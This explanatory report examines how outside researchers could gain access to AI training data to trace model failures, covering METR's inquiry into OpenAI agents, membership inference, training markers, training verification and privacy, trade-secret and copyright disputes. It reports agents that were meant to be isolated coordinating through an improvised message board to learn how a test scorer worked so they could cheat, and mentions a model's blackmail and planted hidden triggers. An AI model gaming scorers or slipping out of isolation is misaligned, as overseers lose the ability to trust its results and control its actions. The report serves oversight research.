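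Within those limits, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

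The agreed questions did not include how this behavior had arisen in training. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, but those incidents were also out of scope. At OpenAI's request, METR added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior, which was the closest any question came to causes. The report therefore describes in detail what the agents did in July, but not which tasks or rewards, if any, had encouraged them to do it.

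OpenAI loosened the terms during the inquiry, and the findings improved. It had planned one two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the message board. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. A researcher who gets only the examples a developer considers relevant could easily miss the cause of a failure.

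The main model would have been unavailable for attribution in any case, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevents anyone from calculating which training examples influenced the behavior.

### What the proposed access levels include

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators, based on the standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

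| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics included, and subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | The same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected and filtered them | More than 20 business days |

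AL2 is meant to match the current state of the art. It requires no more disclosure about training data than AL1 does, because no frontier company appears to have disclosed more than that. Charnock and colleagues discuss controlled querying of datasets as one form of disclosure, but they leave it out of their list for AL3.

AL3 includes one kind of raw training data, the datasets used for safety training. With white-box access to gradients, an evaluator could calculate influence scores for the examples in those datasets. She could also check Anthropic's statement that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. But she couldn't test whether stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because AL3 doesn't include the pretraining text.

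In an earlier proposal on "structured access" from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager (2023) examined what access to models researchers need. Charnock and colleagues, who describe structured access as controlled access to a model through an interface, suggest that the same approach could provide secure access to training datasets.

### When more access stops helping

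Deeper access doesn't always improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the neural network that analyzed the results. They call the queries "data," but none of their experiments gave the auditor training data.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can estimate it from those alone.

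In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, no matter how many queries she made. She did much better when she could see the model's internal values, and more queries then improved her results further, up to about 100 per model.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that a lie gets a higher score than an honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. Access to one internal layer raised this probability by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with one layer and 100 transcripts reached 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. An auditor with one layer and 3,000 transcripts reached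 0.98.

These gains did not carry over well to other kinds of lies. With full access and the most transcripts, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used to train the detector to 0.67 on new kinds. On some new kinds, deeper access made the results worse, possibly because the detector had learned details specific to the first kind. A method that an investigator develops on one known failure will probably also work less well on others.

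Goyal and colleagues leave training data to future work, so their results don't show how much of it an investigator needs. Finding the cause of a failure is probably more like the case of the dishonest developer than the case of the difference between groups, because many different training sets could produce the same outputs. They also mention an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much the data contributed.

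### What reading the data leaves out

Researchers who can read every document can find candidate causes, but to calculate influence scores they need the data and the model in the same place, and enough time to use them. The LoRIF index for Apertus's fine-tuning data took more than a week to build on two chips, longer than METR's six-day inquiry. More chips would shorten the calculation, but someone would have to provide them.

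For a removal test on fine-tuning data, the researcher could submit a list of examples, and the developer could retrain the model without them and run the behavioral test on the retrained model. That model would have to stay in the controlled environment, because it may have memorized private text and nobody can check billions of weights for that. The researcher needs only the rate of the behavior in the models trained with and without the examples.

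Remote execution works well for these calculations because a table of scores or failure rates reveals little of the text. Once the scores have narrowed millions of examples to the few hundred ranked highest, the researcher could read those in a reading room. Combining the two methods would avoid both the blind searching of the biology pilot and the need to read a whole corpus on a laptop.

An outside researcher also needs to be able to publish. OpenAI allowed METR to describe the scope and terms of its inquiry, and METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it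 stands by its conclusions.

A better agreement would let the developer remove personal data and trade secrets but give an independent person the final decision on disputed redactions. It would also prevent the developer from blocking unfavorable results. If a developer could suppress every study that attributed a failure to its reward signal and approve those that ruled it out, the published record would be misleading even if each study in it were accurate.

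### What the developer learns

Supervised access protects the developer's secrets much better than the researcher's. In remote execution, the developer can learn even more from the researcher's code than from a log of her searches, because the code also shows how she measures the failure. In the reading room for the New York Times case, inspectors had to name each reviewer five business days in advance and submit any extra software for approval.

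In evaluations, the main danger is that a developer could train its next model on the test questions. The enclave in the UK pilot prevented this by hiding the questions from Anthropic, although Anthropic could still see the evaluation code. In attribution studies, a developer that knows the hypothesis could also prepare an innocent explanation or revise its records before the study begins.

OpenMined is developing a way for researchers to keep their code private, but a developer has good reason not to trust code it can't read. A program presented as a tool for counting forum posts could hide the text of a post in its output. The developer could limit the output to a few rounded numbers, but that would rule out lists of influential examples. It may be more practical for an independent reviewer to read the code and confirm that it doesn't copy text, without telling the developer what the code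 tests.

### Who pays

The publishers in the New York Times case sent lawyers and experts across the country for the inspections, and they are asking the court to make OpenAI cover the cost. Few safety researchers could afford this. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used OpenAI's models for free, and METR estimates that analyzing the transcripts took about $400,000 in credits. OpenAI also limited how fast the team could work, raising the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. The model that did most of the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models involved in the incident.

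If chips rent for $2.50 an hour, $400,000 would pay for 160,000 chip-hours, enough for eight pretraining runs like those in which Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI. A comparable run on the larger Olmo 3 model would take roughly a million chip-hours and cost $2.5 million, and a removal test needs at least two runs. Only developers and governments are likely to pay for that, and a developer that pays directly can decide when to stop. A fund that all developers pay into, with independent experts choosing the studies, would make it harder for a developer to end a study by withdrawing its money.

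## Checking that the data shown are the data used

Suppose the chatbot's developer lets a researcher run her code on its training data, but her copy is missing the 250 forum posts that taught the chatbot the remedy. Her influence scores will rank some other text highest, and she may conclude that the forum wasn't responsible. This can happen even if the developer is honest. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data after it found the goblin habit, so a researcher who received the filtered version could easily miss the examples that had spread the habit.

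An outside researcher has to check that the model trained on the data she was shown and that it trained on nothing else. The first is easier, because she has the text and can test it against the model. To check the second, she has to detect the effects of text she has never seen. Even showing that a model did not train on one known text is hard, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as a task for future research.

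### Membership inference

A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a text was in the training data. It calculates a score from the probability the model gives each token, and counts the text as training data if the score passes a threshold. Simple or repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it, so a method called Zlib compares the model's score with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

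*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data, using OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It measured the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than a closely matched text from outside it, where 0.5 is chance. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, had the best average, 0.68, but reached only 0.59 on pretraining text. On school mathematics problems with worked solutions, the more effective methods averaged 0.90.

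Testers can identify training data more reliably if they train reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, to learn how much its presence changes the score. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models with up to a billion weights. Under typical training conditions, the probability that the method ranked a random training text above a random unseen one still stayed below 0.7. In one test, where half of all the texts were training data, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the method most confidently identified as training data were not. For many other texts, the verdict could flip when the model trained on the same data in a different order.

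Near-copies cause another error. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on news articles and set their test to give false alarms 1 percent of the time. When the model had trained on a near-copy of an article but not the article itself, the test wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7 percent of the time. A positive result can therefore show that a model trained on certain content without showing which document it came from. That may be enough for a researcher tracing the home remedy, but she wouldn't know whether the developer had taken it from the forum or from a site that copied it.

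In these experiments, the researchers could measure the false alarm rate because they knew the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider can't do this for a commercial model. She would need versions of the model trained without the text, and only the developer could produce them.

### Testing a whole dataset

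Weak evidence about single documents can be combined into stronger evidence about a whole set. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits this idea, called dataset inference, to Maini and colleagues, who combined several scores for each text and tested all the texts together. If the scores follow a bell curve, a probability of 0.59 means that training data score about 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than other text. That difference is far too small to show whether a single post was in the training data. But if a researcher compares 400 forum posts with 400 similar texts that the model can't have seen, the standard error of the difference is √(2/400), or about 0.07 standard deviations, and the expected difference is more than four times as large.

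The hard part is finding the 400 similar texts. Posts written after training ended differ in topics and wording, and the test may pick up those differences instead of whether a text was used in training. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of texts carefully, the results changed by up to 0.42, and the direction depended on the method and the kind of text. The forum's unpublished drafts would be a better comparison, if it had kept any.

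Researchers with the weights can also look for traces of a dataset inside the model. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă et al., 2026) compares the associations between keywords and labels that different datasets produce. It tests this only on text classifiers, such as ones that label emotion, so the method may not work for a chatbot's training data.

### Markers planted in advance

Planting a marker, or canary, before training limits false alarms. Suppose the forum's owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and puts it in a few posts. A model that wasn't trained on that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than the other 999. Random strings are easy to filter out, so *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) designs markers that read like natural text but are easy for a model to memorize.

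Markers can also reveal omissions. If the model recognizes the forum's marker but the developer's dataset doesn't contain it, the dataset is incomplete. This works only for sources that somebody marked before the developer collected the data.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of marker, because a model learns from scores and may not memorize the text. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, wanted to detect whether a company trains on documents that users upload, in breach of its own policy. Their auditor uploads documents containing a rare trigger and asks for answers with a distinctive pattern, such as a sequence of emojis. The auditor then gives answers with the pattern better feedback. If the company trains on these conversations together with the documents, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when it sees the trigger. The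 test score is the average of

log P(pattern | document with trigger) − log P(pattern | same document without it).

Chen and colleagues simulated this with 100 small models for each of two tasks, half of them trained in violation of the policy. With markers in 1 percent of the training conversations, they caught 67 percent of the violations on one task and 60 percent on the other, at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The average score on the first task was only about 0.08, which means the trigger made the pattern roughly 8 percent more likely. The signal disappeared when markers were in fewer than 0.1 percent of the conversations. Ordinary text markers did barely better than chance.

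For a run the size of Olmo 3's, which used 105,000 prompts, 1 percent would be about 1,050 conversations, and all of them would have to pass the developer's filters. The method can show that a developer used a certain kind of conversation in training, but not what else the developer rewarded.

### When the developer discloses nothing

If a developer discloses nothing, an outsider has to rely mostly on membership tests and planted markers. Most of these require token probabilities, which some commercial APIs provide. The outsider can also try to make the model reproduce a long passage, which Zhang and colleagues accept as sound evidence that the model was trained on it. This often fails even for text that was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues estimated that the easiest of the texts they had correctly identified as training data would take about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90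 percent confidence. A negative result on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that the developer left the text out.

A positive result doesn't explain a failure either. Hayes and colleagues found that texts are easier to detect if they are long or appear late in training, but neither property shows what the model learned from them. In the tests on OLMo 2, the methods that worked well on school mathematics did no better than chance on preference pairs, the kind of data that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. An investigator who treated the most detectable data as the most likely cause would have missed the preference pairs.

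A positive result from a marker can show that a developer used the forum despite denying it. In that case, nobody should rely on an attribution study that used the developer's copy of the data.

### Re-running parts of the training

With the developer's cooperation, an outsider can check much more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give a trusted verifier its data, code and checkpoints. The verifier then makes three checks:

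1. **The order of the data.** The developer must calculate a hash of the data, which changes completely if a single character does. The hash determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. A developer that later swapped in different data would get a different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.
2. **Recent memory.** A model fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. The verifier tests a sample of the data at each checkpoint to see whether the model had just trained on the examples the developer listed there.
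3. **Recalculation.** The verifier restarts training from one checkpoint, uses the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer also trained on something else, the weights will differ by more than the small variations between honest runs.

The first two checks take about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. They can't find hidden additions, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden text to test. Recalculation can, and in experiments with a 124-million-weight model it detected 5 percent extra data in a single segment of the run. But recalculating a segment takes as much computing as the original training of that segment, so the verifier can check only a sample of segments.

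Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give a formula for how large the sample must be. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier re-runs *k* segments at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If half the segments of a training run are false, a verifier who re-runs five at random has a 97 percent chance of catching the developer. If 1 percent are false, the verifier needs 299 re-runs for a 95 percent chance. If the developer altered one segment in a run of 10,000, the verifier would have to re-run 9,500 segments for the same chance, nearly the whole training run.

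The 250 forum posts could all fit into one segment. Even if the verifier happened to re-run that segment, the change in the weights might be too small to notice. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, including those that plant hidden behaviors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts during training, so the developer can't hash them beforehand.

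In SciCheck, the developer instead records a hash of its checkpoints and batch order at the end of each pass through the data. The verifier draws the segments to check only after that, so the developer can't prepare only those segments. Nguyen and colleagues have tested the method only on networks with up to 500,000 weights.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a permanent record of training that would let a verifier confirm either that a given text was used or that it was not. With only the finished model, the verifier can check that the evaluation data were kept out of training. To confirm the training set itself, the verifier also needs access to the training data. To be useful here, the record would also have to cover near-copies, since a model can learn the same information from a slightly different text.

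### Zero-knowledge proofs

Choi and colleagues' verifier has to see the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The developer first publishes separate commitments, which work like hashes, to its data and its weights. It then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. A proof that covered every step would settle both of the researcher's claims, because any extra data would have changed the weights.

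*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that adds a second stage in which auditors ask questions about the hidden data and receive answers with proofs. A researcher could ask how many fine-tuning examples mention the remedy and know that the count came from the data actually used.

The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with ZkAudit and Kaizen, which both prove full training steps. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA).

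| System | What it proves | Largest model reported | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Full training steps | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Full training steps | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA | Low-rank fine-tuning steps | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step for 3 to 13 billion weights |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on text the auditor chooses | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

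Some systems are faster on small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL needs less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one of the low-rank fine-tuning steps takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a pretraining run like the larger Olmo 3 model's would take about a billion chip-hours and cost $2.5 billion.

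zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving nothing about how the model was trained. An auditor could use it to get a reliable membership score from a model whose token probabilities are secret, but the score would be no better at identifying training data than any other. For large models, the realistic option is to hash everything during training and re-run a sample of segments. A secure enclave could keep the data private while this happens, if both sides trust the chip's maker.

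### What the developer has to keep

None of these checks works if the developer threw away the records. A hash made after a failure is discovered shows only that nobody has changed the data since the hash was made, so the developer has to make it during training and deposit it with someone else. The hash should also cover the examples in the form the model received. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that definitions of training data should include preprocessing as well as the raw text.

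Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. It requires descriptions, which are not enough to repeat any part of the training.

| Record | What it is needed for | What Annex XI asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all examples | Showing that the data have not changed | The number of data points and their main characteristics |
| Order of the data and random seeds | Re-running a segment | Nothing specific |
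| Checkpoints, with the optimizer's statistics | Restarting training partway through | Nothing specific |
| Versions and settings of the filters | Reconstructing what the developer removed | A description of cleaning and filtering |
| Reward code and graders | Recalculating rewards | What the model is designed to optimize for |
| Reinforcement learning attempts and scores | Finding what the reward favored | Nothing specific |

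The hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 9.7 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pool would fill about 310 gigabytes, and the developer could combine them into a single 32-byte code for publication. Checkpoints are much larger. For a model with 32 billion weights, each checkpoint would need nearly 400 gigabytes if the developer stored three four-byte numbers per weight, so the developer might keep only some of them.

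Nautiyal found only hashes in the logs of reinforcement learning attempts, and hashes can't replace the records themselves. A developer could save the text and scores of each batch and hash them immediately, which would at least guard against later changes. Recalculating the scores also requires the same grader. Anyone can still run Qwen3 32B, which judged Olmo 3's chat answers, because its weights are public. GPT-4o graded the preference data for Olmo 2, and only OpenAI can keep that model available.

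## Privacy, trade-secret, copyright and security objections

Developers have reasons to refuse the access that outside researchers need. Training data contain personal information, the way a developer selects them may be a trade secret, many of the texts are under copyright, and details about them could help attackers. A developer can also argue that outsiders aren't needed, because it can trace failures better itself. The first four risks depend heavily on the kind of access, which can expose the following:

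| Access | Personal data | Trade secrets | Copyrighted works | Help for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Nothing about individuals | The main sources and a rough size | No text | Sites where they could plant text |
| Statistics | Small counts, unless the developer adds noise | The mix, if the tables are complete | No text | What the filters miss |
| Query interface | Any passage a user finds | Whether the developer used a given source | Short excerpts | Whether planted text got in |
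| Supervised access | What the researcher reads on site | Potentially the whole recipe, under a duty of confidence | Approved excerpts | Mostly what the researcher publishes |

### Personal data on the web and in chats

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge in their first filings under AB 2013, California's law on training data, that their training data may include personal information. The people it describes never agreed to let outsiders read it, and each additional reader can do more harm. This privacy objection is strongest for conversations with chatbots. Someone who asks about a rash or an abusive husband may have told nobody else, and a researcher who knows her might recognize her even without her name.

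The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, neither forbids research access nor gives researchers a right to it. Under Article 5, an organization that collected data for one purpose may reuse it for scientific research if it follows the safeguards in Article 89. The organization must use no more personal data than the research needs and, where the research allows, remove names or replace them with codes.

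A researcher who receives the data also needs her own legal basis, and she can't ask millions of forum users for consent. A public university can often rely on its task in the public interest. Others would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that their interest is lawful, that they need the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people in the data don't outweigh it. It is easier to show a need for limited access. If a remote count of forum posts would answer a researcher's question, she would struggle to justify taking a copy. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or religion, and the research exemption for such data varies between countries because it depends on EU or national law.

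In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepted that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for training AI models. It listed factors that affect how people can reasonably expect their data to be used, including whether the data were public, the person's relationship with the developer, and which privacy settings applied. The opinion concerns developers' own use of data, so it doesn't settle what outside researchers may see. But the same factors would weigh much more heavily against showing them private chats than public web pages.

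The GDPR also covers personal data in public web text. A corpus can preserve posts that people have since deleted, or collect scattered remarks that together identify their author. It can also contain posts about people who never chose to appear online.

Researchers can avoid reading most of this personal data. If the developer runs a researcher's code and returns only totals, she learns almost nothing about individuals, as long as the totals are large or have noise added. She may still share legal responsibility for the processing, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that shared responsibility doesn't require access to the data. Some causes of failures also involve little personal data. These include rewards, which are numbers, and model-written text, such as the answers from two Qwen models that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

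Privacy is also a reason for some disclosure. The European Commission expects public summaries of training data to help people exercise their data protection rights, because the summaries describe in one place what a developer scraped and what it collected from users.

The privacy objection is hardest to answer when a failure comes from users' conversations. Suppose a chatbot learned a home remedy from users who praised it as a joke. Counting the praise wouldn't reveal the joke, so someone would have to read some of the chats. Users in the WildChat dataset agreed to share theirs, and a developer could ask some of its own users for the same permission. But the users who joked about the remedy might not be among those who agree.

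### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The trade-secret objection has already reached the courts. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Its main argument, in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), has four steps:

1. The sources and size of xAI's datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because rivals don't know them. For example, a company that trained on an unusual source of legal texts would lose its advantage if others found that source.
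2. xAI keeps this information secret. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for a limited time.
3. Publishing the information would destroy its value.
4. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and AB 2013 offers no payment.

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the law is too vague. It says it can't tell whether the required "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages long. In its view, the law mainly helps competitors, because consumers care about how well a model performs and get little from technical details about its data.

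On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

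xAI came closer to winning on free speech. Extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal treated the summary as commercial speech, because it helps people choose between products. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, since evidence might show that such summaries hardly help consumers. He thought the vagueness claim was unlikely to succeed, because the law lists the topics that a summary must cover.

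Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its appeal. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief for California, together with a coalition of scholars and civil society groups. It compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to hand over datasets or source code. xAI put its case to the appeals court on November 18, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

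Even a complete win for xAI would not rule out confidential access. The company complains, among other things, that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. It also cites court orders protecting training data to show that such data are valuable. In the New York Times case, a court order let the publishers' experts inspect OpenAI's data without making the data public.

### Secrets under a duty of confidence

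xAI relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that Monsanto had to give the government in order to sell pesticides. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. An owner loses that property by revealing the secret to people who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". Publishing a data mix would therefore destroy the secret, but showing it to a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement should not.

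The Court also held that disclosure was not a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed it, but could be one if the law had promised secrecy at the time. A legislature that wanted to open training data to researchers would therefore be less likely to lose a takings claim if it set the rules before developers trained their models. AB 2013 applies to models released since 2022, more than two years before California adopted it, so xAI has a better argument about models that predate the law. Monsanto also received permission to sell its products in return for its data, whereas US developers generally need no permission to release a model.

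A researcher who has studied one developer's data mix may later join a rival, and even with a confidentiality agreement, the developer would have trouble proving that she used what she knew. Remote execution reduces this risk because she sees only results. Some risk remains because reporting the cause of a failure can reveal how the developer trained the model. For example, if she reports that a certain reward made a model dishonest, competitors learn that the developer used that reward. The design of rewards and example answers may be among a developer's most valuable secrets, and researchers often need to see it to explain a failure.

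Fully open models provide some evidence about what such secrets are worth. Rivals can already copy Olmo 3's data mix and the method for choosing its proportions, because Ai2 has published both. A commercial developer with a similar method would therefore lose less by disclosing it. But Ai2 is a non-profit, and public institutions built Apertus, another fully open model, so neither project shows how much disclosure would hurt a company that depends on staying ahead of competitors. IBM and AI21 Labs are more relevant because they sell AI and still scored well in the 2025 transparency index, although many of its indicators don't concern training data.

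The European Commission cites trade secrets to explain why it asks for little information about licensed data, and points out that the copyright holders signed the contracts themselves. These holders already know what they licensed, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a licensed medical archive contained the remedy.

### Copyright and the Anthropic settlement

A developer might fear both that showing works to researchers would infringe copyright and that their findings would lead to lawsuits.

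Researchers can largely avoid copyright infringement. In a reading room, the works stay on the developer's machines, and remote execution needn't give the researcher any text. A search service copies text if it shows passages, but in 2015 a US appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books and display short excerpts in search results. In the EU, the 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them. Researchers might not meet that condition if the developer's license doesn't cover outsiders, or if the developer got the works from a pirate site.

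Lawsuits are a more serious concern. On July 20, 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for using pirated books to train Claude. Authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 per book and have claimed about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books covered (AP, 2026). The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), and the judge rejected arguments that it was too small.

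Anthropic could have had to pay much more at trial. US law normally sets damages at $750 to $30,000 per work and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion.

The settlement followed a ruling that training on copyrighted books was legal but downloading them from pirate sites was not. Under that ruling, an author would have little basis for a claim if a researcher found their novel in the corpus, but could have a strong one if the file turned out to come from a pirate library. Researchers need records of where files came from to trace a failure to a source, and those same records could support an author's claim. Copyright owners have brought dozens of cases, so some judges may still rule that the training itself was illegal.

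A plaintiff might also try to obtain a researcher's findings through the courts. The US has no general rule that protects researchers from such demands, so judges decide case by case. In 1998, an appeals court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. In 2012, the same court allowed the US government to obtain Boston College's confidential interviews with former Irish paramilitaries for a British murder investigation. A promise of confidentiality therefore helps keep findings private but doesn't guarantee it.

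Authors who sue a developer are usually better off demanding the data from the developer than from a researcher, as the news publishers did with OpenAI. A judge may then ask why they need the researcher's notes too. The researcher can further reduce the risk of a court order by leaving the data on the developer's machines and keeping only the scores and counts she needs, because a court can't make her hand over text she doesn't have.

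Her study could still reveal an infringement that nobody knew about. That gives the developer a strong reason to refuse access, but the public shouldn't readily accept the refusal, since the authors may have a valid claim. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using safety research as evidence. This would make developers more willing to cooperate, but it would also deprive authors of evidence for their claims.

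### What attackers could learn

An attacker who knows which sites a developer crawls knows where to plant text, and the work of Souly and colleagues suggests that a small amount would be enough. An attacker who also knows how the filters work can write text that passes them. Information about gaps in safety training could help attackers find harmful requests that the model won't refuse.

Most large developers probably use Common Crawl and GitHub, so naming them in a public summary reveals little. The exact settings of a filter are harder to guess and more useful to an attacker. A developer could keep those settings confidential and still let researchers test the filter on text of their choice under supervision. Developers should also be careful about opening a search service for the training data to everyone, because attackers could use it to check whether text they planted was included.

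Secrecy can also help attackers. If someone has planted harmful documents in a closed corpus, outside researchers can't look for them, and the developer's own safety screening may miss them.

Influence scores can be more dangerous than the training data, because an attacker who could fine-tune a model could use a ranking like the one for bad career advice to do more damage with fewer examples.

Research on why models refuse requests is useful to both defenders and attackers. Habibi and colleagues studied a small Llama model that refused only about 63 percent of harmful prompts, and their method exposed gaps in its safety behavior, such as its handling of religious stereotypes. It also identified fine-tuning pairs whose main effect was unintended, and retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. An attacker could use the same gaps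 to choose requests. Keeping the model's original training data secret wouldn't prevent this, because its weights are public and an attacker could find the gaps without the data.

Security researchers often report a flaw to the software company and publish the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Attribution researchers could do the same. A firm deadline would give the developer time to fix the problem but prevent it from citing security to delay publication indefinitely.

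This works less well for models with public weights. If a researcher finds a phrase that triggers a hidden behavior, the developer can fix the model's next version but can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. The researcher might have to withhold the phrase permanently and publish only a general description of the data that caused the behavior.

### Leaving the investigation to developers

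If developers reliably investigated their models' failures, outside access might not be worth these risks. They have the data, the weights and the training logs, staff who know what each file means, and enough computing power to retrain models. OpenAI traced the goblin failure using records that no outsider had. Developers also want to fix failures that annoy their customers.

Developers have less incentive to look for a cause that would embarrass them or be expensive to remove. Better records and more computing power help them investigate, but don't guarantee that they will ask the right question. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and METR agreed on a set of questions that left out training, and Anthropic hasn't reported testing its explanation for the blackmail by removing the suspected cause.

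Developers also choose what to publish. PYMNTS found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a single dataset in its first filing under AB 2013, and expects other developers to do the same. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. A federal judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, but had not found that the list was incomplete. An outside researcher who received such a list would usually have no court to help her challenge it.

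When outsiders do have the data, they can make progress on their own, as Xiao and Aranguri did with Olmo 2's public preference data.

Outside researchers have biases too. They may favor dramatic failures, which are easier to publish, and they can misread a dataset that an employee could quickly explain. Developers' own investigations are therefore useful even when incomplete, but a company that gets only bad press for publishing one may not publish the next.

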